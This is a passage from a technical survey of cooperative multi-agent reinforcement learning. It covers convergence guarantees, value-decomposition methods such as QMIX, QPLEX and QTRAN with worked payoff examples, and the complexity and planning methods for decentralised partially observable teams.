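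The proof guarantees the second condition by using a window so long that the team will almost certainly find an optimal policy by chance, even if all the agents experiment at their lower rates. In the two-state example, with $g_i=0.0004$, the team is guaranteed only a one-in-100-million chance of doing so in each phase, so the window has to cover billions of phases.

### Three senses of convergence

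The first theorem of Yongacoglu and colleagues extends the idealised result to the real algorithm. For any $\varepsilon>0$, if the agents experiment rarely enough when satisfied and use long enough windows and phases, the probability that their joint policy is optimal eventually stays at or above $1-\varepsilon$. The team may still leave the optimum occasionally, because satisfied agents never stop experimenting. The theorem also covers common interest games, in which agents may have different rewards but all prefer the same set of joint policies to all others.

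In the second theorem, disappointed agents use best replies with inertia, and both experimentation rates are small. The result for teams is the same, but this theorem also shows that agents spend most of their time at equilibria in weakly acyclic games where no policy is best for everyone.

The third theorem gives convergence with probability 1, but the agents need to know in advance what score to aim for. Each agent compares its score with a fixed level. If the score is high enough, the agent keeps its policy and experiments less and less, with probabilities that have a finite sum. If optimal policies score above the level and all others below it, and the phases lengthen fast enough, the team eventually settles on one optimal policy.

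In the coordination game, a level of 1.5 works. At a level of 0.5, the agents may settle at (b, b). At 2.5, they are never satisfied and keep experimenting even at (a, a).

### Simulations and a shared clock

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a team with two agents, two actions and two states, one low-cost and one high-cost. If both agents choose the action that matches the state, the next state is low-cost with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the next state is high-cost with probability 0.95. In the high-cost state, matching has a cost of 13, while another joint action has a cost of 10 but probably keeps the team in that state. With a discount factor of 0.8, the game has one optimal policy and three suboptimal deterministic equilibria. The table shows the share of phases in which the joint policy was optimal.

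| Aspiration | Disappointed agents | $g_i=0.05$ | $g_i=0.01$ | $g_i=0.005$ | $g_i=0.001$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of last 30 phases | Best replies, 10–15% random | 63.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Best of last 50 phases | Always random | 43.2% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Fixed level | Best replies, 20–25% random | 64.8% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Fixed level | No best replies, 20–25% random | 24.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 91.4% |

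For agents that always choose at random when disappointed, the bound is 38%, 76%, 86% and 97%, close to the simulated results. The last simulated figure is slightly below the bound, which is possible because the simulated agents have to estimate their scores. For the agents in the first row, the bound at $g_i=0.001$ is only 24%, but they were at the optimum 97% of the time. Windows of 30 and 50 phases were enough in this small game, although the proof requires far longer ones.

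The phases lasted between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, so even 100 policy updates took at least half a million steps. The theorems guarantee that suitable rates, windows and phase lengths exist, but they don't bound the total learning time.

All the phased methods also require the agents to start and end their phases together. If agent 2 changes its policy during agent 1's phase, agent 1's values mix results from two environments, and both its score and its best replies may be wrong. The agents can avoid this without exchanging messages if they share a clock and a schedule of phase lengths fixed in advance.

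## Do value-decomposition methods find the optimum?

A table of joint actions soon becomes too large to store, and independent learners can take a very long time to find the optimum. Value-decomposition methods store one value per agent and action, as independent learners do, but train all the agents together. During training, a central program uses the state and all agents' actions to fit a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)$, built from one utility $Q_i(s,a_i)$ for each agent. After training, each agent picks its highest-utility action without searching the joint actions. Training relies on the same shortcut, because every Q-learning update uses the highest team value in the next state.

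The shortcut works only if the agents' separate greedy choices form the joint greedy choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this the individual-global-max condition:

$$\arg\max_{a}Q(s,a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(s,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(s,a_n)\Big).$$

When all agents see the state and the state has a single optimal joint action, there are always utilities that satisfy this condition for $Q^*$. For example, each agent can assign utility 1 to its part of the optimal joint action and 0 to its other actions. Finding such utilities is difficult because training has to do so without knowing the optimum.

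### What each method can represent

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add up the utilities, so they represent a Q-function exactly only if it is a sum of one-agent terms. QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network whose weights are never negative and can differ from state to state. Raising one agent's utility then never lowers the team value:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)=f_s\big(Q_1(s,a_1),\dots,Q_n(s,a_n)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

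Such a function is called monotone. It can capture some interactions, but each agent must rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do. The two-action coordination game breaks this rule because a is the better action when the other agent plays a, and b is better when the other agent plays b.

QPLEX starts from the sum of the agents' highest utilities and subtracts a penalty when an agent departs from its greedy action:

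$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)=\sum_i\max_{b}Q_i(s,b)-\sum_i w_i(s,a)\Big[\max_b Q_i(s,b)-Q_i(s,a_i)\Big],\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the whole joint action, so the penalties can be any size. QPLEX can therefore represent any Q-function in which the greedy joint action is the best one.

QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint Q-function and trains the utilities to fit around it. If $\bar a$ is the agents' greedy joint action, the utilities must satisfy

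$$\sum_i Q_i(s,a_i)\ge Q(s,a)\;\text{ for all }a,\qquad \sum_i Q_i(s,\bar a_i)=Q(s,\bar a).$$

Then $\bar a$ is optimal, since for any other joint action $a$, $Q(s,a)\le\sum_i Q_i(s,a_i)\le\sum_i Q_i(s,\bar a_i)=Q(s,\bar a)$. Son and colleagues add a correction term for agents that observe different things. This term can be zero when every agent sees the state.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that QTRAN's proofs show only that it satisfies the individual-global-max condition, although some readers have taken them to show that it can represent every function that satisfies this condition. Suitable utilities exist in a fully observed state with a single optimum. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the values of the best and second-best joint actions, each agent's optimal action can have a utility of $V^*(s)/n$, and every other action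 $\Delta/n$ less. The utilities for any joint action then sum to at least $V^*(s) - \Delta$, which is the value of the second-best joint action, so the sum is never below the value of any suboptimal joint action.

| Method | Q-functions it can represent in a fully observed state |
| --- | --- |
| VDN | Sums of one-agent terms |
| QMIX and weighted QMIX | Those in which no agent's ranking of its actions depends on the others |
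| QTRAN | Any, through its separate joint Q-function |
| QPLEX | Any |

### Fitting the game with a best payoff of 8

Son and colleagues test VDN, QMIX and QTRAN on a one-state game where the best payoff is 8 and there is a penalty of 12 if only one agent plays A. The values in brackets are the best additive fit when the agents explore uniformly at random.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
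| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 (−6.2) | −12 (−4.9) | −12 (−4.9) |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |

Under uniform exploration, the least-squares fit for each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Row A averages −5.33, while rows B and C average −4. The overall average is −4.44, so the fitted value of (A, A) is −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22. Both agents give A their lowest utility, so the team plays a joint action worth 0. In an additive fit, an action's utility depends on its average payoff against a random partner, so the fit fails in the same way as gradient ascent does in the climbing game.

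A monotone fit is more flexible. One such fit keeps the 8 at (A, A) and puts −6 in the other eight cells, for a total squared error of 288. Another ranks A last, with −8 in the five cells where someone plays A and 0 in the rest, for an error of 320. The first is the best monotone fit, and it leads to the optimum. But when Son and colleagues trained QMIX on 20,000 random steps, it ended close to the second, with −8.08 at (A, A), and the agents earned 0. QMIX failed here because training stopped at a worse fit than the best monotone one.

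*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents this game as one where even an exact fit misses the optimum. The paper's fit has −12 at (A, A) and an error of 400, so it isn't the least-squares fit.

Their general point is still correct, as a variant of the game shows. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raise the payoff of (B, B) to 3 and that of (C, C) to 5. Keeping the 8 now requires −5 in all the other cells, for an error of 410. The best monotone fit has an error of 326:

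| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays A | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −8 | 1 | 5 |

So a QMIX team with unlimited data and perfect optimisation plays (C, C), worth 5. An additive fit also leads to (C, C), because C has the highest average payoff.

### Changing the weights of the errors

QMIX can always represent an optimal policy, as Rashid and colleagues note. The table with 8 at (A, A) and −5 elsewhere has the wrong value in eight cells out of nine, yet agents that follow it play optimally. Weighted QMIX keeps the same class of functions but changes which errors matter most, by minimising

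$$\sum_a w(s,a)\big[Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)\big]^2.$$

One weighting gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and all others a smaller weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weighted error is 41 for the table that keeps the 8 and 263 for the table that led to (C, C), so the best fit now leads to the optimum.

This weighting requires knowing the best joint action in advance. Rashid and colleagues approximate the weighting by also learning an unrestricted Q-function and comparing its values with the value of the agents' current greedy choice. They also propose an optimistic weighting, which gives weight 1 to every joint action that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ currently underestimates.

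Rashid and colleagues state that for either weighting and any Q-function, some positive $\alpha$ makes the fit select the right joint action. Ties can break this guarantee, as in the following game.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays a | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | 3 | 3 |

The fit can rank a first for agent 1 only if it gives (a, b) and (b, b) the same value, 1.5, which produces a loss of $4.5\alpha$ under the first weighting. To rank b first, it only has to give (a, a) and (b, a) the same value, just below 4, for a loss of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This loss is smaller for every $\alpha$, so the best fit ranks b first. In that fit, (a, a) ties for the highest team value, but agent 1's utility is higher for b, so the team plays (b, a) and earns 3. The optimistic weighting fails in the same way.

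Exploration also determines how heavily each joint action counts in the fit, since a method that learns from its own play fits most closely the joint actions it plays most often. Suppose two agents in the first game both favour B and each picks an action at random 5% of the time. In every 3,600 steps, on average, both play A once and only one of them plays A 118 times. From these data, A appears to be worth about −11.7.

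In tests by Rashid and colleagues, eight predators lost 2 points whenever one tried to catch prey alone. QMIX and QPLEX failed to learn the task, while both versions of weighted QMIX solved it faster than QTRAN. On one hard StarCraft II map, however, QMIX won some games, while weighted QMIX won almost none until the researchers changed the network for its unrestricted Q-function.

### Stable points

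The agents' greedy joint action affects the training that updates it, because it determines which joint actions the team explores and, in some methods, how much each error counts. Tao and colleagues analyse this feedback at a single state, assuming that the true Q-values are known. They fix the current greedy joint action, minimise the resulting loss, and check which joint action is greedy afterwards. If it is the same one, that action is a stable point, and training can end there. A stable point is strong if every minimiser of the loss makes it greedy again, and weak if only some do.

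A value-decomposition method is guaranteed to converge to the optimum only if the optimum is a strong stable point and there are no others. Tao and colleagues show that three successors of QMIX fail to meet this condition.

| Method | Suboptimal stable points | Can it lose the optimum? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted QMIX | Possible | Yes, in some games for every $\alpha$ |
| QPLEX | Possible, often several | No, once the greedy choice is optimal |
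| ResQ | None | Yes, because the optimum is only weakly stable |

QPLEX can represent the whole payoff table but can still get stuck at a suboptimal joint action. In the first game, suppose (B, B) is greedy and the team explores uniformly. QPLEX can't value any joint action above the greedy one, so its best fit values both (B, B) and (A, A) at 4, halfway between their true payoffs of 0 and 8, and matches the other seven cells exactly. Small changes to the utilities or weights cannot reduce the error, so the team stays at (B, B) and earns 0. *QPLEX* (2020) reports experiments in which the method learned the correct value of 8 for (A, A) in this game, so the outcome can depend on where training starts. Tao and colleagues also give a game in which QMIX easily finds the optimum but QPLEX has two suboptimal stable points.

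ResQ, a method from 2022, has the opposite problem. It adds a correction, which is never positive, to a monotone function at every joint action except the current greedy one. In the variant game, suppose the agents have found (A, A). The monotone part can equal 8 everywhere except at (B, C), where it equals 9, and the correction can bring every cell except (A, A) down to its true payoff. The loss is then zero, but the agents follow the monotone part and switch to (B, C), which is worth 0.

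### Repeating the fit

Tao and colleagues propose multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), which removes suboptimal choices one round at a time. The first round fits the Q-values as usual and produces a greedy joint action $\bar a^1$. Round $k$ then fits only the improvement over the previous choice:

$$\max\big\{Q(s,a)-Q(s,\bar a^{k-1}),\,0\big\}.$$

In the variant game, the agents choose (C, C) in the first round, worth 5. The second round's targets are 3 at (A, A) and 0 everywhere else, which a monotone function can fit exactly, so the agents choose (A, A). In the third round all targets are 0, so no further improvement is possible and the agents keep (A, A).

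The method relies on a theorem about ideal QMIX, which always finds the best monotone fit. If the team explores rarely enough and draws its exploratory joint actions uniformly, a joint action with the lowest target value is never a stable point. From the second round on, every joint action that is no better than the previous round's choice has the lowest target value, so a round can settle only on a better one. Because there are finitely many joint actions, enough successful rounds reach the optimum.

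The theorem doesn't show that the greedy choice settles, and it gives no bound on the number of rounds smaller than the number of joint actions. The program also needs an accurate joint Q-function, so the sampling lower bound for one rewarded joint action among millions still applies. During play, each agent needs to know what the whole team chose in the previous round. If all the agents see the state, each can work this out alone, but otherwise they have to communicate.

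Tao and colleagues tested MRVF with three rounds on random games in which only a few joint actions have positive payoffs:

- With three agents and five actions, 5 of the 125 joint actions pay off, and MRVF always found the best one. QMIX's return was close to that of the worst of the five.
- With five agents and five actions, 5 of 3,125 pay off. MRVF usually found the best one, while the other methods rarely earned anything positive.
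- With five agents and eight actions, 8 of 32,768 pay off. MRVF did better than the others but no longer found the optimum reliably.

In a predator game, eight agents received 10 for a joint catch and a penalty of 0, 2 or 5 for a lone attempt. All the methods did well without a penalty. At a penalty of 5, most of the other methods learned to avoid catching anything and earned about 0, while MRVF still caught prey. As the penalty rose, the share of decisions from the second round increased from 30% to nearly 50%.

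The advantage was smaller in StarCraft II, where one agent's action rarely changes the result much. The table shows the number of scenarios in which each method had the best or worst final win rate. Differences of up to 0.05 count as ties.

| Method | Scenarios where it was best | Scenarios where it was worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
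| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

NA²Q, like QMIX, is monotone. Both did better here than QPLEX and QTRAN, which can represent more.

### Dropping monotonicity

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction on QMIX's weights. The network can then combine the utilities in any way, so its design no longer ensures that the agents' separate choices maximise the team value. In the first game, for example, both agents could have their highest utility for B while the network correctly assigns 8 to (A, A). The loss would be zero, but the agents would choose (B, B) and earn 0.

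Hu and colleagues argue that training avoids such inconsistent solutions. They study a game with one state, known payoffs $y(a)$ and a single optimal joint action. The agents explore through a softmax of their utilities, $\mu_\tau(a)$, and training follows the gradient of

$$L=\sum_a\mu_\tau(a)\big[y(a)-Q_{\text{tot}}(a)\big]^2,$$

including the effect of the utilities on exploration. The analysis assumes that every agent has a unique greedy action, that the temperature $\tau$ is low, and that the network responds to changes in the utilities in a non-degenerate way. Under these assumptions, the paper states that zero-loss solutions are stable if the agents' choices are optimal and are unstable saddle points if they are not.

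The result about saddle points is wrong. $L$ is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never negative, and a solution with zero loss is a global minimum. It cannot be a saddle point, because a saddle point has nearby points with lower loss. The proof also assumes that one agent can always raise the payoff by switching alone to its part of the optimum, but at (B, B) in the paper's first test game, such a switch lowers the payoff from 0 to −12.

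The method nevertheless performed well in tests on two matrix games. The first was Son and colleagues' game with the payoff of 8 replaced by 12. The second had a payoff of 12 at (A, A), 10 whenever either agent played C, and 0 otherwise. The unrestricted network learned both payoff tables correctly and its agents received 12 in each game, while QMIX's agents received 0 in the first and 10 in the second. QTRAN also learned both tables. QPLEX got many of the values wrong, but its agents chose the optimum in both games.

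Removing the restriction was not enough in larger tasks, and QMIX without it did very poorly on a hard StarCraft II map. The full method also adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and changes the learning target. Without the individual-global-max condition, the agents' greedy choices may not give the highest team value in the next state, so the target uses the joint action the team actually played there. The full method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft II maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. On two other maps, it learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at about the same level.

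QPLEX's suboptimal stable points do not contradict the test results of an unrestricted network, because the two analyses treat different losses and architectures. Tao and colleagues hold exploration fixed while they minimise the loss, and the methods they study limit how the utilities combine. Under their test, every joint action is a weak stable point for an unrestricted network, because the network can fit the payoffs exactly with any joint action as the greedy one. This conflicts with the saddle-point theorem, but the loss can't be negative, so these exact fits are minima. The good results must come from the path training takes before it reaches zero loss, which neither analysis describes.

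### Teams of language models

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses QMIX to decide how language models in a team communicate. In each round, every agent picks one of six actions: work alone, broadcast to everyone, query one other agent, collect everyone's answers, pass its output on for checking, or debate with a partner. The combined choices determine who receives whose messages. The reward increases with the accuracy of the final answer and decreases with the number of tokens used.

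The paper includes a corollary that the agents' separate greedy choices are optimal after some finite time. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning with joint actions, the corollary assumes a positive gap between the best and second-best joint actions, and that QMIX's class of functions contains the optimal Q-function. The last assumption requires that no agent's ranking of its six actions depend on what the others do. This seems unlikely for communication, since querying another agent may be worth the tokens when that agent is working alone but waste them when it is already broadcasting.

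The proof also requires QMIX's class to contain every intermediate table, because it updates one entry of the joint table at a time, as ordinary Q-learning does. Suppose the true payoffs are 2 for (a, a), 1 for (a, b) and (b, a), and 0 for (b, b). QMIX can represent this table because it is a sum of one-agent terms. But if all entries start at 0 and the team first learns the two payoffs of 1, the table has 1 for mismatched actions and 0 for matched ones, which no monotone function can represent. A class that contains every possible intermediate table would have to drop QMIX's monotonicity restriction, and the corollary would then be the standard result for Q-learning with joint actions.

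Monotone payoffs don't necessarily shorten the search either. The game with one rewarded joint action among 9,765,625 is monotone, because an agent never lowers the payoff by playing its part of the rewarded joint action.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold exactly only in the tabular case and that deep networks typically reach approximate solutions. Their training is also far too short for the corollary to apply. They train teams of three agents for 50 episodes per subject area, with at most three rounds per episode, so each team makes at most 150 joint choices, fewer than the 216 joint actions available in a single state. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its test results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a team built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 20.8% correctly, compared with 19.2% for both Microsoft Agent Framework and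 LangGraph, two widely used frameworks.

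## Which guarantees survive when agents observe different things?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every agent sees the full state. A robot with a short-range camera doesn't, and neither does a card player who can't see a partner's hand. For teams of such agents, acting separately can lower the best value they can achieve, and finding the best policy is much harder.

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It has the states, joint actions, transition probabilities and common reward of a team Markov game, but the agents need not see the state. After each step, agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_i$. The model gives the probability $O(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid a,s')$ of each combination of observations, given the joint action $a$ and the new state $s'$. Play usually lasts for a fixed number of steps $H$. An agent's policy gives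 an action for every sequence of observations it might have received, because earlier observations may be informative about the state or about what a teammate has seen.

### A greedy action that no agent can compute

Suppose two agents each see a private bit, set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and then choose a or b. The team earns 1 if they choose the same action, except when both bits are 1. In that case it earns 1 only if they choose different actions.

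A controller that sees both bits can always get a reward of 1, but agents that each see only their own bit get at most 3/4 on average. If two deterministic policies match in all three cases where at least one bit is 0, then agent 1's action on a 0 equals both of agent 2's actions, and agent 1's action on a 1 equals agent 2's action on a 0. All four actions are then the same, so the team fails when both bits are 1. Every pair of deterministic policies therefore fails in at least one of the four cases. Randomizing, even with public coins, only averages over such pairs, so it can't raise the maximum. Always playing action a achieves 3/4, so that is the optimum for separate agents.

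With full observation, each agent sees the state and plays its part of the best joint action. Here, even if both agents know $Q^*$ exactly, at least one needs the other's bit to work out its part, whichever best joint action the team selects for each pair of bits.

Other results don't depend on this step. With a fixed horizon there are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so one of them is optimal, and it is still a Nash equilibrium. Agents that take turns switching to strictly better replies still reach an equilibrium, but each best reply is harder to compute because the agent doesn't know the state or what its teammates have observed. The equilibrium may be poor. In the game with two bits, agents that ignore their bits and toss fair coins are at an equilibrium with value 1/2. Radner's theorem rules out poor equilibria for some teams with different signals, but only when actions are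 continuous.

### How hard the optimum becomes

An agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $|O_i|$ possible observations has

$$|A_i|^{\,1+|O_i|+|O_i|^2+\cdots+|O_i|^{H-1}}$$

deterministic policies, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains. With two actions and two observations, that is about 2.1 billion policies over five steps and about $10^{308}$ over ten.

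Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. They showed that deciding whether some joint policy has at least a given value is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions, which may be exponentially long, can be checked in at most exponential time. Here, a solution is a joint policy that lists an action for every history.

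P and NEXP are provably different, so this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption. An NP-hardness result would rule one out only if P and NP differ. If NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then even exponential time is not enough in the worst case.

| What the agents know | Model | Complexity with a short horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
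| Every agent sees the state | MDP | P-complete |
| All share the same incomplete information | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Private observations that together reveal the state | Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete |
| Private observations that may not reveal it | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory, and the known exact algorithms for POMDPs take exponential time. The third row shows that a team's problem can be hard even when the agents' observations together reveal the full state, as they do in the game with two bits.

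The proof relies on the problem of deciding whether given types of tile can fill a square board under rules about which types may be neighbours. A board with $2^{20}$ squares on each side has about 1.1 trillion squares, but its size takes only 21 bits to write down. In a shorter proof for Dec-POMDPs, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman build a game in which chance picks two squares, one bit at a time, and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses 1 if the answers break a rule or if the agents name different tiles for the same square. The game stays small because the state records only how the two squares are related.

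A single agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that fit together without having a legal tiling for the whole board. Two agents that each see one square can avoid every loss only if both follow the same legal tiling, so finding policies that never lose requires solving the whole tiling problem.

This construction doesn't show that a nearly optimal policy is hard to find, because a tiling with one pair of mismatched neighbours on this board would lose with a probability of only about one in $10^{24}$. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) instead models agents as the provers in an interactive proof, who answer a verifier's questions without hearing what the others are asked. It concludes that some complexity bounds stay the same when approximate solutions are allowed. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) cites this work for the claim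 that getting within a given $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is hard.

Letting agents send messages doesn't make the general problem easier. *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) proves that a model with costly messages is equivalent to a Dec-POMDP, because sending a message can be treated as an action and receiving one as an observation. Messages can still help a particular team. In the game with two bits, agent 1 could send a message before the agents act, but only when its bit is 1, so agent 2 can infer from silence that the bit is 0. The team then always earns 1 and sends a message half the time, which is worthwhile if a message costs less than 1/2.

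### The team as one forgetful player

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, treat a team as one player with imperfect recall. In the game with two bits, this player sees the first bit and acts for agent 1. It then forgets both the bit and the action, sees the second bit and acts for agent 2. Conversely, a team can represent any player with imperfect recall, with a different agent acting in each situation the player can recognise.

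Finding the best strategy for a forgetful player is NP-hard, even if the answer need only be within some fixed distance of the optimum. Carminati and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work and include their own proof. The result is NP-hardness rather than NEXP-hardness because they measure running time against the size of the full game tree, which can be exponentially larger than the description of a Dec-POMDP.

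Their newer results describe how the difficulty grows with the amount of private information. They define an information complexity $k$, which is 1 when all team members always know the same things. In the game with two bits, $k$ is 3 because, when agent 2 acts, the team's public knowledge has to allow for three situations, agent 2's own and the two that agent 1 may have been in. For two colluding players in Texas hold'em poker, $k$ is at most 2,652, because each player could hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards.

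Carminati and colleagues can represent all of a team's strategies with a graph of at most $|\mathcal H|(b+1)^{k+1}$ edges, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the size of the game tree, $b$ is the largest number of actions in any situation, and $k$ measures the players' private information. A large game can therefore be manageable if its players have little private information. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every such game in time $2^{o(k)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the tree. The same paper also proves that the dependence on $b$ can't be removed in general.

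### Planning with shared information

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis proposed the common-information approach, which uses what the agents know in common. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) applies it to teams whose members share part of their observations and past actions at every step. Each agent's information then has a common part and a private part $m_i$.

The approach imagines a coordinator that sees only the common information. The coordinator can't choose actions directly, because a good action may depend on $m_i$. It instead gives each agent a prescription $\gamma_i$, a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of $m_i$, and the agent applies the rule to what it has actually seen. The coordinator's belief $B$ is a probability distribution over the state and all the agents' private information, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic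 Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) describes. The Bellman equation then applies again, with prescriptions in place of actions:

$$V_t(B)=\max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n}\mathbb{E}\big[r\big(s,\gamma_1(m_1),\dots,\gamma_n(m_n)\big)+V_{t+1}(B')\,\big|\,B,\gamma\big].$$

Here $B'$ is the belief after the agents share new information. The belief depends only on common information and earlier prescriptions, so every agent can compute it. Each can therefore run its own copy of the coordinator, as long as they all break ties the same way. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) explains that this dynamic program finds optimal strategies for all the agents. In the game with two bits, each agent has four possible prescriptions, and the best of the 16 pairs earns 3/4.

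The difficulty of the problem depends on how much information remains private. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations per step, and the agents share their observations after a delay.

| Delay in steps | Possible private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |

The number of prescriptions grows doubly exponentially with the delay. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues note the same growth in the state space of an earlier algorithm for agents that share the state every $K$ steps. If agents never share anything, the coordinator must choose among complete joint policies. If they share everything immediately, a prescription is just an action, and the method reduces to single-agent planning.

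Some recent guarantees for learning from samples, including the near-optimality result for mean-field sampling, also rely on agents sharing information. Zhang, Shi and colleagues study networked agents that act on their own local states but learn from the states and actions of neighbours up to a chosen distance $h$. Ignoring agents further away causes an error in the estimated values proportional to $\rho^{h+1}$, where $\rho<1$ measures how quickly influence fades with distance. At $\rho=0.5$, each extra step of distance halves this error.

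More information can also make learning harder. In their simulation of maintenance units arranged in a line, a value estimator with 16 features scored 0.676 per agent with a neighbourhood of $h=1$ but 0.392 with $h=3$. With 32 features, the larger neighbourhood did equally well.

### A zero gradient away from equilibrium

When agents see the full state, a small gradient implies a small Nash gap under the conditions of the earlier theorems. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that this fails with partial observation. In their example, agent 2 has only one action, and agent 1 chooses ℓ or r without seeing a hidden state, which then changes.

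| Current state | Next state after ℓ | Next state after r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

The team earns 1 per step in L or R and 0 in M. If agent 1 plays ℓ with probability $p$, the average reward per step is

$$J(p)=1-\frac{1}{1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

At $p=1/2$, the state is equally likely to be L, M or R, so the team earns 2/3. The gradient there is zero, but agent 1 can raise the reward to 10/13 (about 0.77) by changing $p$ to 1/4. It can raise the reward to 1 by always playing ℓ, because the state then reaches L and stays there. The Nash gap at $p=1/2$ is therefore 1/3.

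The gradient vanishes because agent 1 has to use the same probability in all three states. Compared with its current policy, playing ℓ once gains 1/3 in L, loses 1/3 in R and makes no difference in M, so the effects cancel on average. If agent 1 could see the state, it would play ℓ in L and r in R.

The point $p=1/2$ gives the lowest reward $J$ of any $p$, so gradient ascent on $J$ would leave it after any slight disturbance. An entropy bonus with weight above 8/9 would prevent this by making $p=1/2$ the only optimum of the regularised objective.

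### Why the ordinary gradient is short-sighted

DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, use a two-state example in which a poor policy is stable. Action L leads to the left state and R to the right state. Moving between states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The agent can't see which state it is in, so it plays R with the same probability $\theta$ in both. It starts on the left with probability 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.8. Its expected total cost works out as

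$$C(\theta)=5.4+7.8\,\theta-12\,\theta^2.$$

Always playing R has a cost of 1.2, while always playing L ($\theta=0$) has a cost of 5.4. But the cost has a positive slope at $\theta=0$, so gradient descent stays there, and it converges to $\theta=0$ from any starting point below 0.325. A local optimum can therefore fail to be an equilibrium, even when the agent's only limitation is that it can't tell two states apart.

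The gradient measures only the effect of playing R once before returning to the old policy. From the left state, doing so loses 2 on the move right and another 2 on the move back. Playing R several times in a row would increase the total reward, but for tiny $\theta$ the probability of playing it twice is proportional to $\theta^2$, which doesn't affect the slope at zero.

DeWeese and Qu's $k$-step policy gradient samples a deterministic policy, follows it for $k$ steps and then samples again. In the example, the agent chooses "always L" or "always R" for each block of $k$ steps, which changes the slope at $\theta=0$.

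| Steps per sampled policy, $k$ | Slope of the cost at $\theta=0$ | Gradient descent leaves "always L" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.8 | No |
| 2 | 1.1 | No |
| 3 | −1.1 | Yes |
| 4 | −2.1 | Yes |

Their theorem covers any set of deterministic joint policies, including those in which each agent acts only on its own current observation. Training searches over all probability distributions on this set. At any stationary point or local optimum, the expected cost of a policy drawn from the distribution exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the set by at most

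$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ bounds the size of the cost at each step. Projected gradient descent and mirror descent approach this bound with an additional error proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ updates, if the objective is smooth. The bound is cautious. In the two-state example it is $80\times0.8^k$, which rules out the poor policy only from $k=14$, although three steps are enough. With $\gamma=0.9$ and costs between 0 and 1, a guaranteed gap of 0.1 requires $k=64$.

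The best deterministic policy without memory can also be a weak benchmark. Suppose an agent starts in the first of two states that it cannot tell apart. Action a earns 1 in the first state and moves the agent to the second, while action b earns 1 in the second state and moves it back. In each state, the other action earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the best deterministic policy without memory earns a discounted total of 1. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin at every step earns 5 in expectation, and an agent that remembers to alternate earns 10.

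### The cost of searching over joint policies

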